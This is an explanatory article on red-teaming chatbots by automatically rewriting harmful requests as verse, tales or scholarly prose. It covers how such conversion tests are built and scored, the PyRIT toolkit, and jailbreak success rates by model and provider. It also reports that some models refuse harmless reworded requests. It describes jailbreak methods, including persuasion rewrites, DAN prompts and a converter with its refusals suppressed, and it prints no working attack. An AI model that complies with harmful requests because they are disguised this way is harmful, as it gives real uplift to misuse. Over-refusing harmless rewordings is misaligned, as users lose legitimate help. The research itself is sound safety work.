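# Automated style conversion of harmful prompts: its use in red-teaming and the ethics of publishing converters

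## What is a style converter, and what does it test?

A style converter is a program that rewrites a prompt in another form, such as a letter, a poem or literary commentary, while keeping what the prompt asks for. In most current work, the program is a language model with a fixed rewriting instruction. Safety researchers test a chatbot by taking a list of harmful requests that it mostly refuses in plain wording, converting every request, and counting how often the chatbot answers the new versions.

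### How models learn to refuse

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse in a later stage called post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the two steps OpenAI uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with good answers, and for a plainly harmful prompt the good answer is a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

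For years, OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT to comply in full or refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt suggested. Yuan and colleagues, all OpenAI employees, say this works well against openly malicious prompts but is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. They show two prompts that request exactly the same technical information, one worded a little more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model refused that one and answered the other in full. One pair of prompts is only an illustration, though it comes from the company that trained the model.

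With GPT-5, OpenAI changed safety training to judge the answer instead of the prompt. Each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A very helpful answer that clearly breaks the safety policy (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0) gets a reward of 0, while a refusal that offers some useful alternative (*h* = 0.5, *s* = 1) gets 0.5. In a controlled comparison on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, the new training made answers safer when the intent was ambiguous and left safety about the same on openly malicious prompts. The comparison did not involve style conversion, though the new training would probably help against disguised requests too.

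Other developers use other training methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three of them on three small open models: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model or reduce its general ability, and that developers can correct with small edits. No method met all three criteria, and they caution against treating any of them as a complete solution.

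### What a list of blunt requests can show

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before somebody else does. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives the aim as discovering, measuring and reducing harmful outputs. Researchers often measure these outputs with standard test sets. A prominent test set, AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, across twelve categories of hazard.

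Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, observe that the leading safety benchmarks usually contain extremely explicit requests with little disguise, and that models look safest when a request resembles the examples on which developers trained refusal. A high refusal rate on these benchmarks suggests that a model will refuse harmful requests when they are made bluntly. It does not show whether the model has learned to recognise a harmful goal or only the wording usually used to express it, because either would produce the same score.

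*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, responded to the same requests in plain and altered form. Plain requests about violent crime drew an unsafe response 1.56% of the time, the lowest rate among the eleven hazards tested. Alteration raised that rate to 16.67%, the largest increase for any hazard. The rate rose by only about two points for suicide and self-harm, and it fell for sexual content. A model's score on the plain requests was therefore a poor guide to its score on the altered ones. The alterations were of many kinds, most of them not literary, and the automated labelling made many mistakes, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

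Gentler rewording has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests and wrote four other versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Averages across the five models changed little, and no version was the most dangerous for every model. But of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording, between 5% and 13% got an unsafe answer in at least one other version. Chance does not seem to explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, none of the requests handled safely at first later got an unsafe answer.

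### The basic terms

The documentation page *Converters* for PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, uses "converter" for anything that transforms a prompt before it is sent, including encoding, translation and turning text into images or audio. A style converter is one kind of converter that rewrites ordinary language into other ordinary language.

The **seed prompt** is the plainly worded request that goes into the converter. Its **surface form** is its wording, genre, language or layout, as distinct from what it asks for. The **target model** is the model whose refusals are being tested. **Intent preservation** means that the converted prompt still asks for exactly what the seed prompt asked for. A converted prompt is a **jailbreak** if it gets the target model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse.

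Somebody then has to label the responses safe or unsafe. Usually that is a further language model, the **judge model**, with people checking a sample. The labels feed the standard measure, the **attack success rate** (ASR):

ASR = number of unsafe responses ÷ number of all responses

Suppose a researcher sends 1,200 converted prompts, collects one response to each, and the judge labels 300 of them unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is 300 ÷ 1,200, or 25%. To see how much the conversion contributed, the researcher also needs the rate for the unconverted seeds. If those drew 60 unsafe responses, the baseline is 5% and the conversion accounts for the other 20 percentage points. Maple and colleagues call this difference the resilience gap. Across all their models, hazards and attacks, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap can be negative: three of their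 eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered prompts than to the plain ones.

### A harmless conversion

Take this seed prompt:

> How do I bake a loaf of white bread at home?

As a formal letter it might become:

> Dear Sir or Madam,
> I should be most grateful if you would explain to me how one bakes a loaf of white bread in a domestic kitchen.
> Yours faithfully,
> A. Reader

And as a short verse:

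> The shop is shut, the bin is bare,
> I've flour, and an hour to spare:
> how does one bake, at home, alone,
> a plain white loaf to call one's own?

The letter is longer and more formal than the seed, with a greeting and a signature. The verse has rhyme, a small scene and a speaker with an empty bread bin. Someone who knows how to bake could still answer all three with much the same recipe.

The verse does contain a slip, because "an hour to spare" could be read as a time limit and the seed mentioned none. A cook who read it that way might suggest soda bread, since yeast dough normally needs more than an hour. The phrase is there for the rhyme, and this is how intent drifts in practice. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, concede that some drift of meaning is inherent in putting a request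 into verse. The drift hardly matters for bread, but it can spoil the comparison in a safety test, because answering a milder question than the seed is not a failure, and answering a worse one is a failure on a different test.

Researchers also convert harmless prompts to test for **over-refusal**, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about bread written in rhyme. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts in the same ways as their harmful ones. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other version. The harmless and harmful prompts did not match item by item, so the two sets of figures can be compared only loosely, but they suggest that rewording can lead a model to refuse harmless requests as well as to answer harmful ones.

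### How it differs from other attacks

A style converter rewrites a request as a single message that the target can read without decoding, and it needs no search procedure. Three other techniques differ from it in these respects. Character encoding replaces the letters of a request with other symbols, which the target must decode. An optimised suffix is a string of characters, often meaningless to a person, that a search procedure finds and attaches to a request to make refusal less likely. Multi-turn pressure leads the target towards the harmful request over several messages and adapts to its replies.

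Published tests do not always separate style conversion from other techniques. Galisai and colleagues change the style of each request and also place the result inside a fixed analytical task, so their benchmark measures the combined effect. To clarify such distinctions, MLCommons sorts single-message attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each attack to exactly one class. MLCommons (2026) argues that without such a scheme, organisations test different, unstated sets of attacks and nobody can justify a claim about coverage.

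### From hand-written prompts to converted benchmarks

Early testers wrote their attacks by hand, which was slow and expensive and limited them to attacks they could think of. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write the attacks instead. In their scheme, which later work has kept, one model writes the test prompts, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher. Of its replies to half a million machine-written questions, 18,444 (3.7%) were offensive.

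They then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies more often. In the most aggressive setting it succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept exploiting the same weak spot. The model also wrote these questions from scratch instead of rewording plain ones, so they could show that the chatbot failed but not whether it would have refused the same request in other words. Starting from a seed prompt makes that comparison possible.

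People also continued to write attacks by hand. Later in 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 of these attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while other types of model showed no such trend. Meanwhile, users shared elaborate jailbreaks of their own, the best known being the "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") family.

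Researchers next automated the rewriting of existing requests. In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated AdvBench, a published list of harmful requests, into languages with little training data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the translations got past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time. This converted a whole test set, though by language rather than genre. Zeng and colleagues then catalogued persuasion techniques from social science and used them to rewrite harmful requests automatically. Their paper, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), reports an ASR above 92% on Llama 2-7b Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure is for ten trials, so it is not comparable with a rate from one attempt per prompt. All these results predate 2025 and describe models that developers have since replaced several times, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would fare.

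In 2025 researchers began converting entire standard safety benchmarks into other genres and attack formats. MLCommons built version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark from 1,200 AILuminate prompts and used the plain versions as the baseline. Bisconti and colleagues had a model turn 1,200 AILuminate prompts into verse with one fixed instruction. In 2026 Galisai and colleagues, from the same laboratory, extended the approach to five styles from the humanities, producing a benchmark of 7,047 items. All three sets started from AILuminate prompts, so each converted prompt has a plain counterpart with a known hazard category, and nobody had to write the new versions one by one.

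Anyone who wants harmful answers can use a converter as easily as a developer can to find where a model fails to refuse, and needs no access beyond the ordinary prompt box. For that reason, Maple and colleagues published their scores and methods but withheld the altered prompts, the templates and the code.

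## How is an automated conversion test built?

A conversion test has seven stages. Researchers choose seed prompts, rewrite them, check that each new version still asks for the same thing, send both versions to the target models, label the responses, have people check a sample of the labels, and compare each converted prompt's results with its seed's. A mistake at any stage can change the measured attack success rate even if the target models behave the same.

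### Choosing the seeds

An average over seeds depends on which hazards the seeds cover. If half of them concern fraud, the result will mostly describe how models handle fraud. Test builders therefore spread their seeds over hazard categories and report a rate for each.

Four of AILuminate's twelve categories concern crime: violent, non-violent and sex-related crime, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. The prompts are based on a written standard that defines each hazard and explains how to decide whether a response violates it (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The benchmark tests general-purpose chatbots on one prompt and one response at a time, so it leaves out harms that build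 up over a long conversation.

The poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues used a version with 1,200 English prompts, 100 in each category. Half are written as if by a skilled user and half as if by an unskilled one, so researchers can check whether apparent expertise affects refusal. This version matches the size and categories of the DEMO set, which MLCommons released publicly and which is a tenth the size of its full practice set. MLCommons keeps a separate official set private so that developers cannot train their models on the test prompts.

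When two research groups start from different seeds, their results may differ because one group picked easier requests. Zhou and colleagues, for example, drew their 370 requests from two other public lists and sorted them into physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. Their set has no category for defamation or privacy, so their average and the poetry study's average cover different mixtures of requests. Sharing seeds removes this difference, but groups may still use different models, settings and judges.

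MLCommons discourages training on the public DEMO prompts but cannot prevent it. A model trained on them would probably refuse the plain versions more reliably than it refuses equally harmful requests it has never seen. The baseline would then be too low, and the effect of conversion would look too large. Converting prompts from the private set would avoid this problem, but only MLCommons runs tests on that set.

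Some of the seeds may not be plainly worded, either. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.datasets.mlcommons_ailuminate_demo_dataset*, which loads the DEMO set into the company's testing toolkit, describes the prompts as human-generated and a mix of adversarial and non-adversarial. If "adversarial" means already trying to get around refusal, the baseline includes some disguised requests.

### Rewriting them

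A language model can rewrite a request in almost any genre. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues used deepseek-r1, an open-weight reasoning model, as the converter and instructed it not to make the harmful content worse. They converted each prompt in a single step and did not adjust individual prompts or retry those that failed to get a harmful answer. If they had kept revising failed prompts, the results would have reflected persistence as well as style.

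Zhou and colleagues made three of their four alternative versions with software that takes no instructions and therefore cannot refuse. One method, back-translation, uses a translation program to put an English sentence into a language very unlike English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and then back into English. The bread question from the previous section might come back as "How can I make white bread in my house?" The second method translated the request into Chinese without translating it back.

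The third method was programmatic code-switching, which mixes two languages within a sentence. It follows a linguistic theory in which one language supplies the grammatical frame and another supplies some of the content. The program found the noun phrases in an English prompt, translated them into Chinese and kept the English frame. In the bread question, "How do I bake" would stay in English and "a loaf of white bread" would be translated into Chinese.

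These methods work the same way on harmful and harmless sentences, but they cannot turn a request into a letter, a tale or a poem. They could not even produce an indirect question, so Zhou and colleagues had to use a language model for that version. The three methods also relied on the same translation software, so a quirk in it could affect all three versions of a request. Machine translation also has known weaknesses. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project in which the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes, partly because MLCommons' main suppliers had relied on machine translation.

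Only a language model is practical for converting prompts into a literary style. Translation methods are still a useful comparison because they show how much the tested model's answers vary when nobody has tried to disguise the request.

### When the converter refuses

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to rewrite them. Zhou and colleagues call it self-defeating to use such a model as the converter, because it refuses or distorts the prompts the test needs.

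If the converter refuses outright to rewrite some seeds, those seeds are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 seeds and the converter refuses the 200 most blatant ones. Given the plain wording, the target responds unsafely to 2% of those 200 and to 12% of the other 800, so the baseline for the full set is 10%. If style has no effect, the 800 converted prompts will still draw unsafe responses 12% of the time, and comparing them with the full baseline will wrongly show an increase of two percentage points. The researcher can avoid this error by dropping the 200 seeds from the baseline as well, but the result will then apply only to requests that the converter does not refuse.

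Distortion is harder to notice. A converter may turn a request for instructions into a general question about the subject, which the target may answer harmlessly. If the judge compares the answer with the original request, it will probably label the answer safe, and the test will understate the danger of the style. If the judge counts any willing engagement with the topic as unsafe, the test will overstate the danger. A converter may even return a refusal instead of a rewritten prompt. If nobody notices, the target receives that refusal as its prompt, gives a harmless reply and is scored as safe. Zhou and colleagues arranged for failed conversions to be flagged for manual review so that no substitute entered the test unnoticed.

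Some earlier studies avoided a separate converter by asking the target model to rewrite the request and then answer it. Zhou and colleagues object that this mixes two abilities. A model that rewrites poorly may look safe because it garbled the request, and a model that refuses may be refusing the rewriting task itself.

The usual remedy is to use a converter that refuses less often. Zhou and colleagues generated their indirect questions using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 with its refusals suppressed. This reduced the gaps, but the rewriting was not always faithful. Their judge found that 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% of the translated versions.

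### Checking what the new version asks for

Researchers can check a conversion at several levels of strictness. The loosest check compares the texts as strings of characters. Zhou and colleagues accepted a back-translated paraphrase only if it was neither almost identical to the seed nor very different from it. This catches a program that changed nothing or produced nonsense, but it can miss a change in meaning, because adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

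Bisconti and colleagues checked whether each poem stayed in the hazard category of its seed and discarded fewer than 1% of the poems. The poems they kept may still differ in intent from their seeds, because a poem can still be about violent crime while asking for something vaguer or worse than its seed did.

The strictest of these checks tests whether each converted prompt requests the same thing as its seed. Zhou and colleagues had a language model, Claude, do this once per converted prompt, since the answer does not depend on the target. Claude also judged the safety of the responses, so a single misunderstanding could affect both measurements. The researchers recommend having an independent judge repeat the check, and note that no standard benchmark exists for testing whether a harmful request has kept its intent.

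### Querying the targets

Each target should receive exactly the same text under the same settings. Temperature is an important setting because it controls how random the model's choice of words is. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero, where the model should nearly always choose the most likely next word, and gave all five targets the same background instructions. Even so, 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses to the same prompt differed in wording. The safety labels did not change, but researchers still need to measure random variation even at temperature zero.

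Zhou and colleagues also cut off each response at 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words. A limit saves money, but a model may begin with a paragraph of background and reach the harmful detail only after the cutoff. They say their test may therefore have missed some unsafe answers.

Bisconti and colleagues sent 2,400 prompts, half plain and half in verse, to each of 25 models and collected about 60,000 responses. They kept each provider's default safety settings, which is closer to what a customer would encounter but makes a failure harder to trace. A commercial service may have filters around the model, so a refusal may come from a filter instead of the model's own training.

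A target model can also serve as the converter or judge. In the poetry study, all three judge models were among the 25 targets, and one of them, deepseek-r1, was also the converter. A model might judge its own answers leniently or respond unusually to prompts written in its own style. Zhou and colleagues chose a judge from outside the companies whose models they tested, but DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the indirect questions and answered them. Its unsafe rate fell from 18.9% on the seeds to 6.8% on those questions, the largest fall among the five models. This could be because the rewriting softened the requests or because the model was familiar with its own phrasing.

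### Judging the responses

The test's designers must decide what counts as unsafe. Zhou and colleagues asked their judge whether the response refused and whether it gave practically useful help with the original request. Bisconti and colleagues used a single label, and their definition of unsafe included willing engagement with a harmful request as well as usable instructions. A willing reply with no practical content could therefore count as safe in the first study and unsafe in the second, so the two studies could report different success rates for identical answers.

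Older tests often searched responses for stock refusal phrases. When Zhou and colleagues tried such a detector, it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe answers that their judge found. Tests now usually use language models as judges, sometimes in groups. Bisconti and colleagues took the majority vote of three models and had a person review every response for which the models' labels differed.

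That rule directs human attention to uncertain cases but misses mistakes that all three judges make, so people also need to check a sample that includes unanimous decisions. In the poetry study, five annotators gave 2,100 labels to 600 responses across models, hazards and prompt types. That is about 1% of all responses, although the paper's introduction says 5%. Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's decisions, and included extra unsafe ones. In a random sample, most responses would be safe, so a judge that called everything safe would agree with the human most of the time.

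### Comparing each prompt with its seed

Even after the labels are final, comparing the average for the seeds with the average for the converted prompts can hide changes in individual results. If 30 seeds go from safe to unsafe after conversion and 30 others go from unsafe to safe, the two averages are the same, even though the wording changed the outcome for 60 requests.

A paired comparison compares the response to each seed with the response to its converted version. When Zhou and colleagues translated their 370 requests from English into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's responses changed from safe to unsafe for 24 requests and from unsafe to safe for 2. The unsafe response rate therefore had a net increase of 22 ÷ 370, or 5.9 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the increase, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the 26 requests whose safety label changed. If translation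 made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 would occur about once in 95,000 times.

Few of their comparisons were this clear. They ran 20 of these tests, one for each model and version, and the typical test had only about 26 changed labels. With so few, a test would reliably detect an effect only if nearly four in five of the changes went the same way. A set of several hundred seeds can therefore miss a moderate effect, especially if the researcher splits it by hazard. In the 1,200-prompt AILuminate set, each category has only 100 seeds.

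### PyRIT

Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT automates much of this work. Microsoft explained at its release that testers had to try many strategies several times to find even one type of failure, and that doing this by hand for every type of harm was slow and tedious. In a test of one of its Copilot assistants, Microsoft's team generated several thousand harmful prompts, sent them and scored the responses in hours instead of weeks.

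The toolkit consists of parts that a tester can exchange separately. According to Microsoft's documentation, the main ones are:

- **Datasets** hold the seed prompts and other starting material. One available dataset is the AILuminate DEMO set, with its hazard labels.
- **Converters** may use a language model or be ordinary programs. A converter can also leave the prompt unchanged, so plain seeds can go through the same process as the rewritten ones.
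- **Targets** receive the prompts. A target is usually a language model, but it can be another kind of system, such as a storage account that a model will later read.
- **Scorers** label the responses, for example as true or false or on a graded scale.
- **Memory** stores the conversations and scores. With a complete record, a researcher can apply a new judge to old responses without querying the target again.

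A further component, called an attack, connects these parts and decides what to send next.

Microsoft's AI Red Team reports that it has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot products and Phi-3 models. This self-reported count covers red-teaming in general, so it provides little evidence of how well style conversion works. Microsoft also warns that automation does not replace manual testing. Its testers use the automated results to find areas that deserve attention, then explore those areas themselves. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool* describes the current toolkit as having a graphical interface for human-led testing.

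PyRIT is still under active development. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new features for the AI Red Teaming Agent in its Foundry platform, which uses PyRIT to test both models and agents. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. Version 1.0.0 renamed several basic concepts and changed how the toolkit stores conversations, so older scripts and results must be converted to work with it. A study that uses PyRIT should therefore state which version it used.

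Rubinlake advises against using PyRIT's scores as an automatic condition for releasing software, since scoring by language models varies from run to run and produces false alarms. It also recommends keeping the stored material in an isolated environment with access controls. This precaution applies to any conversion test, because the records may contain working attacks and the harmful answers they produced.

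### One pass or a search

A one-pass test sends each converted prompt once and records the result. A search instead uses the target's replies to decide what to try next. PyRIT supports both approaches, and in its multi-turn attacks the score of one reply helps determine the next message. Other searches generate many variants of a request and stop when one succeeds.

Both kinds of study report an "attack success rate", but they usually count different things. A one-pass rate counts unsafe responses, while a search rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

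1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and more than 99% after a hundred. The increase comes only from the number of attempts, since the target is equally safe in all three cases.

The formula cannot convert a published search rate into a one-pass rate, because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the next. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if a model's responses to the five versions of each request had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have drawn at least one unsafe answer, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%. Trying several versions still found more failures than trying only one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to at most 14.9% of requests in any single version, but to 27.8% in at least one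 of the five.

Searches often run at a higher temperature, so some of their successes are luck. One such method, best-of-N jailbreaking, tries hundreds of variants. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which about 20% of its successful attacks failed when repeated. A search that stops at the first "unsafe" label also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, and its mistakes were independent, a hundred safe responses to one request would produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

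One-pass conversion suits comparing models because every model receives the same prompts and the same number of attempts. It probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, since an attacker can try again after a refusal. Search estimates that risk better, provided the study reports how many attempts it allowed and how often the successful prompts worked a second time.

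## How much does style change how often models refuse?

Converting harmful requests into literary or scholarly genres raised the average rate of unsafe responses from below 10% to 43% and 56% in the two largest tests. Individual models differed much more than these averages suggest. Some answered most of the converted requests, and a few still refused nearly all of them.

Icaro Lab, part of the company DEXAI, ran both tests. It shares many of its researchers with Sapienza University of Rome. Between November 2025 and April 2026 it published a study of poems, a study of tales, and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which covers several genres. The first two studies used nearly the same target models and the same three judge models, so their results are easier to compare with each other than with the benchmark's.

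### The poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. The requests covered four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes software that copies or modifies itself without permission.

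Across 25 models from nine providers, 62% of responses to the 20 poems were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response to every poem, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none. Twelve models had unsafe response rates above 70%, while four had rates of 10% or less. With only 20 poems, each response changes a model's rate by five percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5 (10%) and GPT-5 mini (5%) is one poem.

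The study's best-known result, the 62% figure, does not show how much the verse contributed, because Bisconti and colleagues report no rate for the same 20 requests in prose. Some of the models might have answered a few of them without the verse.

The second part of the study tested the 1,200 AILuminate prompts in machine-written verse, with the plain wording as a baseline. The plain prompts drew unsafe responses 8.08% of the time and the verse 43.07%, an increase of 34.99 percentage points. Paraphrase and translation had much less effect, barely changing the averages that Zhou and colleagues measured. Bisconti and colleagues also cite earlier MLCommons results in which a collection of specialised attacks raised the unsafe rate by 19.82 points. The comparison is rough because MLCommons used different judging rules and started from a much higher baseline (20.11%), but one fixed conversion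 into verse seems to have raised the unsafe rate at least as much as attacks that people had designed for that purpose.

Verse made the success rate about five times higher on average, but some models changed far more. The rate for DeepSeek's chat model V3.1 rose from 8.81% to 76.71%, the largest increase in percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had the largest relative increase, from 2.93% to 55.44%, or about 19 times its baseline. The claim in the paper's abstract that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times is presumably based on this model.

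One model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave unsafe responses less often to verse (0.60%, or roughly 7 responses) than to the plain prompts (2.27%, or roughly 27). The paper's title calls adversarial poetry a "universal" technique, which is too strong for the converted prompts, although Haiku did respond unsafely to two of the 20 hand-written poems.

#### Hand-written and machine-written verse

The hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 43% for the converted ones. The writers' skill may explain part of the gap, but the hand-written poems also covered only four severe risks, while the converted ones covered all twelve AILuminate hazards.

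The gap between converted prompts and hand-written poems was widest for some of the models with low attack success rates on the converted prompts. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B had a rate of 8.94% on the converted prompts and 50% on the hand-written poems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 9.69% and 45%. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of about 35% on both. A low rate on machine-written verse is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse harmful requests from a person who writes well and chooses what to ask.

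#### Differences between hazards

Verse raised the unsafe rate for all twelve hazards. Privacy had the largest increase, from 8.07% to 52.78%, followed by non-violent crime (39 percentage points) and indiscriminate weapons (38 points). The smallest increases were for sexual content (25 points) and for suicide and self-harm (28 points). MLCommons' altered prompts had little effect on those two hazards, but verse still at least tripled their unsafe rates.

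### The tales study

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues reported a similar test with short cyberpunk stories. They wrote 40 stories by hand, covering the same four risks, and tested them on the 25 models from the poetry study and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

On average, 71.3% of responses to the tales were unsafe. Rates ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and 20 of the 26 models exceeded 50%. These figures cannot measure the effect of storytelling alone, because the tales have no plain baseline and, as Bisconti and colleagues say, involve more than a change of style.

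It is also unclear which prompts the average covers. The paper describes 40 tales, and the caption above its results by model refers to all 40. The captions above the results by risk, provider and model size refer to the ten best-performing prompts, yet all three tables give the same overall rate of 71.3%. If that rate covers only the ten most successful tales, the rate for all 40 must be lower.

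Failure rates varied less between models on the tales than on the hand-written poems. Most of the models that had failed badly on the poems did about as badly on the tales, or slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate fell from 100% to 86%, and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp's from 95% to 70%. The models that had resisted the poems did much worse on the tales. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 10% to 43% and GPT-5 mini's from 5% to 35%, while GPT-5 nano, which had refused every poem, failed on 38% of the tales.

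The order of the risks changed too. Harmful manipulation had the lowest success rate with the 20 poems, an average of 44%, and the highest with the tales, 95%. The rate for loss of control was 68% with poems and 46% with tales. Only three poems covered manipulation and four covered loss of control, so chance or the particular requests may explain much of the reversal. Success rates for weapons requests were nearly the same with poems and tales (53% and 51.5%), and those for cyber-offence were high with both (78% and 89.7%).

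Models may sometimes refuse a prompt without detecting harm in it. Bisconti and colleagues found that models that refused a tale usually declined the whole task or gave a minimal reply, and rarely identified the harmful content. They suggest that these models may just be cautious with unusual prompts. If so, the models might also refuse harmless tales, but the study did not test this.

### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

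For its third test, published in April 2026, Icaro Lab returned to converting AILuminate prompts by machine, this time into several literary and scholarly genres. The test covered 31 models and included a newer generation than the two earlier studies, with models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The original prompts drew unsafe responses 3.84% of the time. After conversion, the rate averaged 55.75%, ranging from 36.8% to 65.0% depending on the method. Because even the least effective method raised the rate almost tenfold, poetry is unlikely to be a special case, although the benchmark's added analytical task may account for part of the increase.

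The models fell into two groups. Ten had rates between 9.2% and 41.1%, and the other 21 had rates between 54.2% and 81.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Flash Preview the highest.

An overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of harmful request a model answers unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe responses to the converted requests about indiscriminate weapons, while DeepSeek V3.2 gave them to 90.7%. The spacing of the percentages suggests that each model answered about 45 such prompts. But Opus 4.6 gave unsafe responses to 34.8% of requests about financial advice and 31.0% of those about elections, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 21.7% and 7.1%. GPT-5.4 mini had a fairly low overall rate of 22.5%, but its worst category was weapons, at 33.3%. A developer who worries mainly about catastrophic misuse would rank these models differently from one who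 counts every unsafe response equally.

Across all 31 models, the averages for the three broad risks were 58% for weapons, 57% for cyber-offence and 55% for harmful manipulation. The benchmark's harmful manipulation category includes violent crime, hate and sexual content, so its figure is not comparable with the manipulation figures for the poems and tales.

### Differences between providers

The model's provider mattered more than any other characteristic that Bisconti and colleagues examined. The table below gives their results for the 1,200 plain prompts and the converted verse, next to the results for the hand-written tales. The increases were calculated from unrounded figures, so a few differ by 0.01 from what you get by subtracting the figures in the table.

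| Provider | Plain prompts (%) | Converted verse (%) | Increase (points) | Tales (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 62.15 | 79.9 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 56.91 | 86.7 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.32 | 62.20 | 55.87 | 91.2 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 48.76 | 85.0 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 46.15 | 77.8 |
| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 38.19 | 91.2 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 23.11 | 52.5 |
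| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 6.95 | 50.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 3.12 | 47.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates in all three columns of results. For the other providers, the rate on plain prompts predicted the rate on verse poorly. Moonshot's models looked safer than xAI's on plain prompts but were considerably less safe on verse, so a customer who compared the two on a standard benchmark would have misjudged which was safer against this kind of attack.

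Bisconti and colleagues found no systematic advantage for closed models and attribute the differences between models to each provider's own safety work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, had a rate of 66.73% on verse, against 8.94% for GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights anyone can download.

On the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, the three Claude models again had low rates, from 9.2% to 25.5%, and Google's four models had high ones, from 68.4% to 81.0%. A single average for OpenAI would hide the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, which had rates of 30.2% and 22.5%, and the two open-weight GPT-OSS models, which had rates above 55%.

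Five models appear under the same name in all three studies, so their results give some idea of how much the choice of test matters. The figures are percentages of unsafe responses.

| Model | Plain prompts | Converted verse | Hand-written poems | Hand-written tales | Humanities Benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 33 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8 | 8.9 | 50 | 57 | 55.6 |
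| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 23.3 | 65 | 77 | 59.5 |
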